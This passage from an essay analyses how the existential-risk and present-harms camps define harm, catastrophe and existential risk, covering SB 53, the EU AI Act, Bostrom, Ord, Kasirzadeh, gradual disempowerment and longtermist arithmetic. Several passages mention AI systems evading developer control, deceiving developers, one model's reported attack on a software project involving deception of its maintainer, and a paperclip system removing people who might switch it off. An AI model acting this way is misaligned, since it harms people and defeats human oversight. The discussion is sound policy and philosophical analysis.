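The camps' usual positions can reverse on jobs. Someone who believes the first premise has to expect AI to become capable of most human work, and so has a strong reason to predict large job losses. A critic who thinks the technology is mostly hype has to explain such losses differently, perhaps by saying that managers replace people with inferior software because it is cheap or fashionable. If that critic is right, service quality should fall and some employers should start hiring again, whereas the jobs are less likely to return if the systems can do the work. A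 member of the existential-risk camp may therefore predict far more unemployment than this critic and still think that policy should deal with the risk of extinction first.

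## Disagreement about what counts as harm, catastrophe and existential risk

Two people who both expect software to take over most office work and many government decisions may describe that outcome differently, one as an existential risk and the other as a social problem. They may differ only in vocabulary, or they may disagree about what policy should prevent. Definitions also have practical effects, because a law on "catastrophic" risk applies only to events that fit its definition.

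### Three meanings of harm

On the usual definition, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. A false face-recognition match that puts a man in a cell overnight harms him. This comparison makes some losses hard to classify. If an employer replaces a clerk with a chatbot a month before the office was due to close, AI has cost the clerk only a month's pay.

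People can also be wronged, meaning that someone violates their rights or fails in a duty to them, even if no one is left worse off. Suppose a hiring program marks a woman down because of her sex, but a stronger candidate would have got the job regardless. She is no worse off than she would have been otherwise, but the firm has still discriminated against her. Müller and Spielkamp's defence of basic rights covers such wrongs, which would not appear in a count of lost jobs or money.

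Structural injustice is a lasting, unfair disadvantage that results from many separate actions rather than a single event. For example, landlords, banks and employers in one city might all buy scoring programs that treat a gap in someone's work history as a mild warning sign. Each resulting refusal might be lawful and even reasonable, but people who had spent years caring for relatives could be unable to rent, borrow or get work.

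Under the comparative definition, extinction would harm everyone alive at the time, but not the people who would never exist as a result, because they are not worse off than they would otherwise have been. Anyone who also counts the loss of future generations, as longtermists do, needs another notion, such as the loss of the good lives those people would have had.

### Catastrophe in Californian and European law

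California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes it as the first American legislation on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The damage must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

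- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The figure of 50 is a political choice. An earlier version of the bill set the line at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The single-incident condition probably matters more than the number. It excludes structural injustice, and if a model helped ten unconnected groups kill 40 people each, it would also exclude those 400 deaths because no single incident would cross the line.

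SB 53 has a lower threshold for the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. One death or injury is enough if it results from a loss of control over the model. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Mythos 5's attack on a real software project in July 2026 would probably meet neither condition, because it injured nobody and the deception was aimed at the project's maintainer, not at Anthropic, the model's developer.

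The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines "systemic risk" without setting a minimum number of deaths. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the European market, and be able to spread at scale. The impact may come from the models' reach or from foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act presumes that a model is capable enough to be covered if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold of 10^26.

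The European definition includes fundamental rights, so it can cover much of what the present-harms camp worries about, while California's is limited to sudden disasters. But the European definition is also vaguer. It doesn't specify how many discriminatory decisions amount to a systemic risk, whereas a company can work out whether an accident killed more than 50 people.

### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions of existential risk

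The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its present technical sense. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect (one person, a locality or group, or everyone) and by whether the victims could recover. A "terminal" outcome kills its victims or permanently and drastically reduces their chance of living the life they want. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning it would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

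Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, changed the last part of the definition to the destruction of the potential for "desirable future development". Humanity could therefore become immensely powerful and still suffer an existential catastrophe if its civilisation developed in an irreparably bad way. Bostrom also included permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes close to its greatest possible technological ability.

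The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a definition quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, but an outcome counts only if very little of that potential remains.

Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* points out that "existential risk" in everyday use means human extinction. Philosophers have reasons for avoiding this simpler definition. Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity is bound to die out eventually, if only when the universe can no longer support life, so the catastrophe must be dying out too early.

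The technical meaning of "existential catastrophe" can differ greatly from the everyday one. Under Ord's definition, an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone, and people might not even notice it. Ord gives the example of an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress, and compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child. A worldwide ban on new technology, adopted to prevent extinction by AI, would therefore itself be an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever lift it. The definition also affects how much forecasters disagree, since those who give very different probabilities of extinction give more similar ones when more outcomes count as bad.

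Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the dominant definition of existential risk depends on the loss of vast amounts of future value, and therefore relies on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. (Transhumanists want technology to transform human abilities.) The objection is strong against counting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, because someone who would be content for humanity to live well on Earth for a million years with roughly today's technology has no reason to call that a catastrophe. It is much weaker against counting extinction as one, since extinction is terrible on almost any view of ethics.

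### The destruction of particular peoples

In his 2002 scheme, Bostrom classifies genocide as a "local terminal" risk and notes that it has already destroyed several Native American nations. He would classify a Nazi-style empire that ruled the world for a decade as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover. He adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, and that such an empire could be terminal for the groups it persecuted. But he also describes the worst disasters in history as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

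Some accounts describe the end of the world as something Indigenous peoples have already experienced. In a University of Oxford podcast (2026), one speaker calls colonialism an apocalypse and says Indigenous peoples have "lived through an end of sorts". Political Theology Network's *The end of this world portends the birth of a new one* quotes the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Whyte, who says that some Indigenous peoples already live in what their ancestors would probably have called a dystopian future.

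This objection is partly about the word "existential". Bostrom needs some term for dangers to everyone, and other writers can use "existential" for dangers to a people as long as they say so. The more serious part of the objection is about how to measure the loss. If only humanity's total potential matters, the flourishing of other peoples could make up for the destruction of one, yet it would not bring back the lost people's language, laws and way of life. A critic who argues this can still agree that extinction is worse, since it would destroy every people at once. But the critic denies that it is so much worse that only extinction belongs in the top category.

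### Decisive and accumulative risk

In a 2023 interview, Geoffrey Hinton said that his worries "are different" from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) cites this remark as an example of a common mistake. Kasirzadeh argues that an existential catastrophe could result from one overwhelming event (decisive risk) or from smaller harms that wear society down until it collapses (accumulative risk). The argument for each type of risk depends on a chain of causal premises.

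| Premise about | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system has harmful goals | Many AI systems each cause limited damage |
| Spread | It can reach almost every important system | Each kind of damage spreads through a few connected systems |
| Growth | Each gain in power makes the next one easier | Different kinds of damage make one another worse |
| Correction | Nothing can restrain the AI system | Institutions gradually lose their ability to recover |
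| Outcome | The AI system directly causes the catastrophe | A further shock causes a collapse that nobody can reverse |

The standard example of decisive risk is a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It acquires computers, then factories and power stations, and removes people because they might switch it off. To illustrate accumulative risk, Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake evidence has made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people distrust every official response after years of disinformation, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

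The story shows how the harms could interact, but it doesn't isolate the effect of accumulation. The hypothesis is that a weakened society could collapse after a modest shock. The shock in the story is a simultaneous attack on the power supply of three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of disruption during the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that damage can spread worldwide, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent. Permanence is the least supported premise in the argument, and a catastrophe is not existential without it.

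### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower route that requires neither a collapse nor an AI system that seeks power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them in line deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need human work and thought.
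3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards behaviour that is bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Failures spread between systems, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
6. People could therefore lose the ability to direct resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently, and might eventually be unable to feed themselves.

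Much of the argument depends on the second step. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so firms need people as workers and customers. Governments need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to today's oil states, which can give their citizens less attention because they don't depend on taxing them.

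Obvious remedies may only move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people will come to depend on the government for their living at the same time as it stops depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on AI ownership of assets, faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent people's interests, but they think nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

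*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups Kasirzadeh's argument with that of Kulveit and colleagues under gradual loss of control. Both describe a process that starts slowly. Kasirzadeh predicts growing fragility followed by a collapse, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think the economy might keep growing and public services might improve while people lose influence. A government that watched only for signs of breakdown could miss this loss of influence.

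Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process, such as strikes, political movements and open conflict. The criticism of Kasirzadeh is largely fair, because resistance in the 2040 scenario mostly adds to the chaos. It is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and argue that better surveillance and automated security forces would make protest less effective. But their argument requires resistance to fail in most of the world's important countries, and they explain why it might fail without giving evidence that it would. Jedlička also points out that conflict could itself be the disaster, if fear of advanced AI provokes major upheaval before the technology arrives.

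### Whether the accumulative view joins the two camps

Kasirzadeh presents the accumulative view as a way to reconcile the camps. If manipulation, surveillance and insecurity could add up to an existential catastrophe, someone concerned only with existential risk has a reason to work on all three. Governments could combine central control of the most powerful systems with separate monitors for fields such as finance, security and elections. The monitors would share data about damage that spreads from one field to another.

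Under the accumulative view, the two camps would work on some of the same problems, but for different reasons. Kasirzadeh's list of social risks includes discrimination and hate speech. Neither is a main heading in the 2040 scenario, though discriminatory profiling appears there as one violation of rights. A biased hiring program may never threaten civilisation, so the existential-risk camp could fully accept the accumulative view and still give fixing that program a low priority. The present-harms camp would object to the program even if society were perfectly stable.

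The view adds three causal claims to the observation that present harms are numerous and serious, and each claim needs its own evidence. Without these claims, the view would only rename those harms.

Researchers could test the claim that different kinds of harm amplify each other by asking whether towns that lose many jobs to AI become more vulnerable to AI-generated disinformation than similar towns that do not. Another claim is that society is losing its ability to recover. If so, successive shocks of similar size should take longer and longer to repair. The claim that a collapse would be permanent is the hardest to test, because there has never been a permanent worldwide collapse. Kasirzadeh proposes computer simulations, but their results would depend heavily on what the modellers assumed about recovery.

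Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measurements: labour's share of national income, AI's share, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. A falling labour share would support only the first step of their argument. They would also need evidence that governments and firms give people less attention as they depend less on them, and that people cannot reverse the change.

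Researchers should also decide in advance what would count against the theory. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries along a path of growing fragility, so a good year would not refute the theory. A series of shocks that left institutions stronger should count as evidence against it. Kasirzadeh leaves locating the dangerous thresholds to later research, and until someone does that, almost any pattern of events could seem to fit.

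### Chalmers's test for verbal disputes

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, gives a method for finding out whether people disagree about the world or only about a word. The two sides stop using the word and look for a sentence they still dispute, whose truth or falsity would settle at least part of the original argument. If they find one, the dispute is about more than language; otherwise it is probably verbal. For example, two people who agree on Pluto's size, orbit and surroundings may have nothing left to dispute once they stop using the word "planet".

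People use "existential" to mean different things. Suppose a campaigner says that AI is already an existential threat to some communities, and a forecaster replies that no current AI system poses an existential risk. The campaigner means that AI threatens the survival of those communities, and the forecaster means that today's systems won't end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Both claims could be true, so this part of the dispute is only about the word. They may still disagree about whether AI endangers those communities, or about how much priority to give to preventing the loss of a people.

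Hinton and Kasirzadeh, by contrast, still seem to disagree about causes when the word is removed. Hinton's remark suggests that the harms Gebru describes would not lead to extinction or permanent collapse, whereas Kasirzadeh thinks that harms of this kind might. Chalmers stresses that no question is verbal in itself, because whether a dispute over it is verbal depends on what the two people already agree about.

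In the earlier example, a hiring program marked a woman down for her sex, but she would not have got the job anyway. Both her lawyer and the company's lawyer accept these facts, but hers says the program harmed her and the company's says it did not. If they agree that the company owes her compensation, they disagree only about what "harm" means. If the company's lawyer thinks the company owes her nothing, they disagree about what people are owed when someone violates their rights without making them worse off.

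The test has to be applied carefully to "harm" because, as Chalmers warns, banning a basic moral term can leave people unable to express a real disagreement. If the lawyers gave up "harm" and then "wrong", "unfair" and "owes", they might seem to agree only because they had no words left to state their disagreement.

Restating claims without the word "harm" can also expose a false agreement. The two camps would probably both accept that governments should prevent serious harm from AI. But one person may mean that governments should stop violations of rights, and another that they should save as many present and future lives as possible. They will disagree when they have to decide what to fund.

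**"AI safety."** Wharton's *SB 53* calls the Californian law the first in the United States focused squarely on AI safety, by which it means preventing mass harm or serious economic damage. A critic could reply, as Bristow and colleagues argue, that biased policing software is a safety issue too. If they drop the phrase "AI safety", both sides can agree that SB 53 requires developers to assess the risk of large disasters but not of discrimination. They can still disagree about whether the law should have required both, which is a question about policy.

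Verbal disputes can still matter. Chalmers gives the examples of "torture" and "terrorism", since applying either word to an act changes how people treat it. Calling a risk "existential" or a project "AI safety" has some of the same effect. If a government funds an institute for AI safety, the meaning of the phrase may determine whether a team studying biased policing software can apply for the money. People arguing over the phrase could settle that question more directly by discussing what the institute should study.

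### Three hard cases

The definitions differ on how to classify a permanent worldwide surveillance state, a cyberattack that kills a thousand people, and a slow loss of human control over institutions.

| | Surveillance state | Cyberattack | Slow loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves people worse off? | Yes, for most | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Wrongs people? | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Structural injustice? | Partly | No | Possibly |
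| Catastrophic under SB 53? | No | Depends on how the model acted | No |
| Existential for Bostrom and Ord? | Yes, if it destroys most of humanity's potential | No | Yes, if permanent and drastic |

The two camps should find it easiest to agree about a permanent surveillance state. The present-harms camp already objects to surveillance, and Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* lists both permanent global totalitarianism and extinction as examples of existential risk. SB 53 does not cover such a state, because there is no single incident, and the law also exempts lawful activity by the federal government. Earlier tyrannies relied on police and soldiers who could refuse orders. If AI removed that weakness, a surveillance state might last much longer, but nobody living under it could know that it would be permanent. A similar regime in one country would not be existential under Bostrom's definition,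 however long it lasted, unless it ruined the prospects of humanity as a whole.

The cyberattack kills twenty times as many people as SB 53's threshold requires, but it may not count as a catastrophe under the law. It qualifies if a frontier model carried it out with no meaningful human oversight, but not if criminals directed the model at every stage, unless the model also evaded someone's control. The distinction makes sense in a law about AI systems acting on their own, though the harm to the victims is the same in either case. On the accumulative view, the important question would be whether hospitals and power companies repaired their defences afterwards or were easier to attack the next time.

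Slow loss of control is the hardest case to classify because people might be better off by every ordinary measure. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version in which incomes rise, crime falls and elections continue, but AI systems make most of the important decisions and voters can no longer change them. They still regard this as an enormous loss of human potential. Someone who cares only about welfare might call it a success, while someone who thinks people should govern themselves would object even if nobody became poorer. Many people concerned with present harms already make that objection to decisions by a handful of technology companies.

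## Disagreement about how much each harm matters

Two officials could agree that a biased hiring program will wrongly reject 50,000 people next year and that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone this century, and still rank the two problems differently. In stasis theory, this is a dispute about quality, because they accept the same facts but disagree about how bad each harm is. They might disagree about how much weight to give future generations, small probabilities, or injustice, or about whether causing harm is morally worse than failing to prevent it.

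### Whether future people count equally

Longtermists argue that a person's date of birth matters no more, morally, than their place of birth, and that the future could contain vastly more people than the present. On the strongest version of the view, the best things anyone can do today are good mainly because of their effects on the far future. The philosopher Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examines a well-known calculation by Bostrom, who imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years. At a hundred years per life, that makes 10^16 lives. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, would then save on average:

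10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

That is 100 million lives, which is more than almost any policy on present harms could hope to save.

People who hold a person-affecting view reject this sum. They think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. In the version relevant here, the only people who count are those who will exist whatever we decide, so the absence of later generations does not make extinction worse.

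The philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of two wars, which Thorstad discusses in *High risk, low reward*, shows how far apart these views are. One war kills 99% of humanity and the other kills everyone. With 8.2 billion people alive, the second war kills 82 million more than the first, so on the person-affecting view it is about 1% worse. Parfit thought it many times worse, because it also prevents every later life. Public opinion varies with what people are asked to consider. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

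The usual objection to the person-affecting view is that large policies change who is born. If a government lets an industry ruin the climate, for example, the policy might also change where people work and whom they meet. After two centuries, it might be that nobody alive would have existed under a better policy. If their lives are hard but worth living, the policy is worse for none of them, so nothing is wrong with it on this view. Defenders of the view can reply that whoever comes to exist has a right to a decent world, and that this right doesn't oblige anyone to create more people.

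The present-harms camp can accept such a right. Müller and Spielkamp agree that future individuals matter and that people today should try to leave them a decent world, but they object to the arithmetic longtermists add to this claim.

### Counting only people alive today

Concern about extinction doesn't depend on that arithmetic. The table below includes only the roughly 8.2 billion people now alive and assumes the catastrophe kills all of them. The 0.12% and 20% figures are the median estimates of the sceptical and the worried forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, and the one-in-a-million figure is there for comparison.

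| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Expected deaths | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,200 | about 110 |
| 0.12% | about 10 million | about 130,000 |
| 20% | about 1.6 billion | about 22 million |

Someone who counts only deaths among the living would rank extinction by AI below road accidents if they used the sceptics' figure. If they used the worried forecasters' figure, they would put it at about three times air pollution's 7 million deaths a year. The second result is 167 times the first, entirely because the forecasts differ, since both rows use the same values.

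The number of expected deaths is an average over possibilities rather than a prediction, since either nobody dies in this catastrophe or everyone does. The calculation also counts everyone alive now as killed by an extinction in 2099, although most of them will have died of something else by then. It gives no weight to false arrests or lost jobs.

Shulman and Thornley make a more careful argument of the same kind, using the cost-benefit methods that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They consider AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

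1. Toby Ord puts the risk over the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. Combined, that is at least 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade.
2. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is therefore about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
3. A package of preventive measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
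4. That reduction would save 181,500 American lives on average.
5. The lowest value the Department of Transportation uses for a statistical life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. After discounting at 7% a year for ten years, it is still worth $646 billion.
6. About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The "value of a statistical life" is calculated from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley used cautious estimates throughout. With the figures they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

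The third step is the weakest. To get the 0.1-point reduction, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours, and they judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They don't derive the figure from evidence about particular measures. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, so the argument supports the package better than it supports the AI part.

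By their figures, spending ten billion dollars on the AI part would break even if it lowered the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. That is about 1/700 of the decade's AI risk on Ord's estimate, but about a tenth if the sceptics' 0.12% is spread evenly over the years to 2100. It is possible but far from obvious that the programme could remove a tenth of the risk.

Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't base policy on longtermism, because it would require measures that voters would reject. If the loss of future generations outweighs nearly everything else, a government should build sealed colonies to repopulate the Earth, raise taxes to pay for them, and cut pensions and medical care that do little to prevent extinction. They argue that governments following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, since they would already fund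 the most effective measures and each further measure achieves less. Longtermists could still persuade citizens to pay for more. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges for survivors.

### Thorstad's objections to the longtermist sum

Thorstad accepts the longtermists' values for the sake of argument, including the equal importance of future people, but disputes their calculations. One mistake he finds in Bostrom's calculation is overlooking the difference between risk per century and total risk over a billion years. To have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity needs an average risk below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%. Bostrom's apparently tiny reduction in total risk therefore requires making the average century roughly 100,000 times safer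 than these longtermists think this one is.

The second mistake Thorstad identifies is ignoring other dangers. Preventing a pandemic does less for the far future if something else is likely to kill everyone soon afterwards. Thorstad reworks a 2017 estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme. One version of that estimate put the cost at $18–50 per year of life saved. If the total risk of extinction is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. Thorstad's third complaint is that longtermists neglect how populations change, including the possibility that they shrink.

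A simple model in *High risk, low reward* leads to a surprising result. Suppose each century of human life has the same value, v, and each century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Surviving the present century is then worth v/r on average, counting this century and all the later ones humanity can expect. An action that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r. Its value is therefore:

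(f × r) × (v / r) = f × v

Halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half a century of human life, because the size of the risk cancels out. Halving the larger risk removes more danger, but it also protects a shorter future. Half a century of life for all of humanity is still an enormous benefit, though much smaller than the astronomical figures that longtermists use to rank extinction above every other problem.

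Longtermists can restore the high value by assuming that humanity is in a "time of perils", with high risk now and very low risk later. If the risk stays at 20% for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the same action is worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom, wealth or settlements in space would make humanity safe quickly enough. But he sets aside the possibility that advanced AI would end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. This omission matters a lot for the AI dispute, because some people in the existential-risk camp expect a superintelligent system to do this if developers have made it safe.

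Another reply, raised in the discussion of *Extinction risk and longtermism*, is that Thorstad gives too little attention to uncertainty about which model is right. Someone who gives the most favourable version only a 1% chance should still value the action at 1.6 centuries or more, sixteen times what the simple model implies. Thorstad's calculations therefore refute a longtermist who is confident that risk will stay high, but not one who is unsure. They also do little to weaken Shulman and Thornley's argument, as *High risk, low reward* concedes, because some measures may be worth their cost for people alive today.

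### Whether to multiply small probabilities by huge losses

All these calculations use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. People who make many decisions this way usually do more good over time than people who ignore small risks, because many small risks add up to a large one.

Philosophers call the main objection "fanaticism". If you always multiply the size of a benefit by its probability, you will give up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough gain. With Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction is worth 10 million lives, so you would choose it over saving a million people for certain. Müller and Spielkamp make this kind of objection to longtermist arithmetic.

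Fanaticism is a good objection to the longtermist sum but a poor one to the table of expected deaths. A 20% risk isn't small, and even 0.12% is about an American's chance of dying on the road over ten years, a risk that hardly anyone thinks it fanatical to reduce with seat-belt laws.

A seat-belt law, however, is almost certain to save thousands of people, while on the sceptics' figure an AI treaty would almost certainly save nobody, because no catastrophe was coming. Someone who wants public money to make a fairly certain difference could accept the 0.12% and still choose seat belts. The existential-risk camp can answer that if both policies reduce each person's chance of death by the same amount, each person has the same reason to want either one. This answer seems right about individual safety, but it doesn't address the difference in quality between the estimates, since the road figure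 comes from counting deaths and the AI figure comes from judgement.

Müller and Spielkamp add an objection that should matter even to someone who ranks harms by multiplying their probability by their size. They suspect that longtermists favour dangers whose causal chains are short and easy to model. As an example of a longer chain, violations of human rights could weaken a democracy, which could then fail to cooperate with others, leaving humanity unable to deal with an existential threat. They consider this route about as plausible as misaligned AI, but accept that showing a bias against such routes would take empirical research.

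### Whether injustice adds weight

Many people think a loss matters more when it falls on someone who is already badly off, and even more when it results from injustice. A rejected job application harms a poor applicant more than a rich one, and if the employer discriminated, the applicant has also been wronged. Some philosophers add that duties to repair past wrongs take priority over duties to benefit the far future.

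The existential-risk camp can object that extinction would kill the worst off along with everyone else, and that extra weight changes the ranking only if it is large enough. Suppose, for illustration, that one policy prevents injustices as bad as 100,000 deaths, and another removes a tenth of the risk of extinction. On the sceptics' figure, the second policy saves about a million people on average, so injustice has to count about ten times as much as other harm for the first policy to win. On the worried forecasters' figure, it has to count about 1,600 times as much. A moderate weight for injustice can therefore change the ranking when the forecast risk is low, but makes little difference when it is high.

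Müller and Spielkamp would reject the comparison itself. They hold that moral worth does not add up across people until it outweighs present duties. A court releases a wrongly arrested man without first checking whether someone else would gain more from its time. This reply is strong against trading one person's rights for small benefits to many, but weaker against disasters, because most defenders of rights would allow some violations to prevent mass death. They then have to decide how probable the disaster must be to justify a violation, so their disagreement with the existential-risk camp becomes partly about forecasts.

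Official cost-benefit analysis already does more than count harms. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have recommended placing a higher value on preventing cancer deaths than accidental deaths, because dying of cancer is usually worse. The US Justice Department once counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. An agency could similarly count what citizens would pay to end algorithmic discrimination, but a right that depends on what other people would pay for it is hardly a right in Müller and Spielkamp's sense.

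Cost-benefit analysis can also exclude people. Reducing the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 5 million lives worldwide on average, less than 4% of them American. Shulman and Thornley's main calculation counts only the American lives. But they treat the other lives as a further reason for the spending, and they note that the Biden administration counted harm to foreigners when it estimated the cost of carbon emissions.

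### Whether causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it

One argument for putting present harms first is that people and institutions should stop doing wrong before they try to protect the world from other dangers. Pushing someone into a river is usually worse than failing to pull them out. By the same reasoning, a police force that makes false arrests with face-recognition software is causing harm, whereas a government that neglects research on extinction is only failing to prevent it.

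The principle that seemed to favour the present-harms camp also counts against anyone who builds a system that might kill everyone. Extinction by AI wouldn't be like a stranger falling into a river, because somebody would have built the system. A drunk driver wrongs the people on the pavement even if nobody is hurt, and Jacob Coxon accused two AI companies of something similar when he said they were gambling with people's lives. Franzen also quotes Coxon's charge that "neither company is acting responsibly". Current Affairs condemns the companies whether or not extinction follows, on the grounds that AI "clearly risks causing many kinds of catastrophic harms".

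A defender of the principle can reply that it still matters for governments, which make false arrests themselves but only regulate AI laboratories. That is true, but governments also only regulate the private firms that use biased hiring programs. Whether someone causes a harm or allows it depends on who acts, not on when the harm occurs. If you leave broken glass on a path, you are responsible when a child steps on it, whether that happens tomorrow or next year.

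### An attack on utilitarians from the existential-risk camp

In *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026), Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, attacks some of his own side's values. Utilitarians judge actions by the total well-being they produce, no matter who has it. He warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AI systems and might risk human extinction to bring it about.

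The worry has a basis in the longtermist definitions. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk concerns the loss of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines. If happy AI systems replaced humanity, a longtermist who counted only total well-being might not consider it a catastrophe. Someone who counted only people now alive would, because they would all be dead.

In replies in an Effective Altruism Forum thread titled *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, one reader pointed out that an AI system outside human control would pursue whatever arbitrary goals it had, so even a person who wants a universe of happy machines has to solve control first. A utilitarian might also doubt that AI systems can be happy, or fear that they would suffer. Another objection was that Hendrycks treats impartiality as wrong because he dislikes where it leads, when slave owners would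 have disliked its conclusions too. These replies show that utilitarians needn't accept extinction, but some still might. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website for their book about superintelligence, that they hope people will one day build minds that surpass humanity, but that wiping out humanity to get there would be "a grotesque tragedy".

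Hendrycks proposes a different ethical theory in *Eigenism* (2026). It starts from the fact that people can copy, pause, branch or merge an AI system, so ordinary ideas of survival and self-interest don't fit it. Critics in the forum thread say the theory gives more weight to those one is more closely connected to. One critic says a table in the paper implies that the family dog has about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. If that reading is correct, the present-harms camp would find the theory even harder to accept than utilitarianism, because many of the people the camp wants to protect are strangers to the decision-makers.

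### Whether the camps differ mainly in values

Some of the sharpest disagreements are between people with similar values. Yampolskiy and LeCun, for example, agree that extinction would be terrible but hold opposite, extreme views of how likely it is. Thorstad adopts Bostrom's way of valuing the future but reaches a very different result because he makes different assumptions about later centuries.

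People with similar fears also respond differently. Coxon resigned from Anthropic, while Hubinger leads research there and Amodei called for a slower pace. Their forecasts alone don't explain the difference. They may disagree about values, such as whether it is wrong to work for a company that imposes this risk even if your own work reduces it, or about cause and effect, such as whether safety researchers inside a company make it safer.

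Müller and Spielkamp think values are the root of the dispute. They argue that genuine dialogue is impossible while longtermist methods dominate, because a longtermist cannot treat present harms as comparably important without giving up the method. This fairly describes someone who relies on Bostrom's sum. It doesn't fit Shulman and Thornley, who want far more spending on preventing catastrophes but would keep longtermist arithmetic out of government policy. It also doesn't fit the podcast guests Koçak and colleagues studied. Values were a small part of those guests' disagreement about extinction, though the study didn't compare the two camps.

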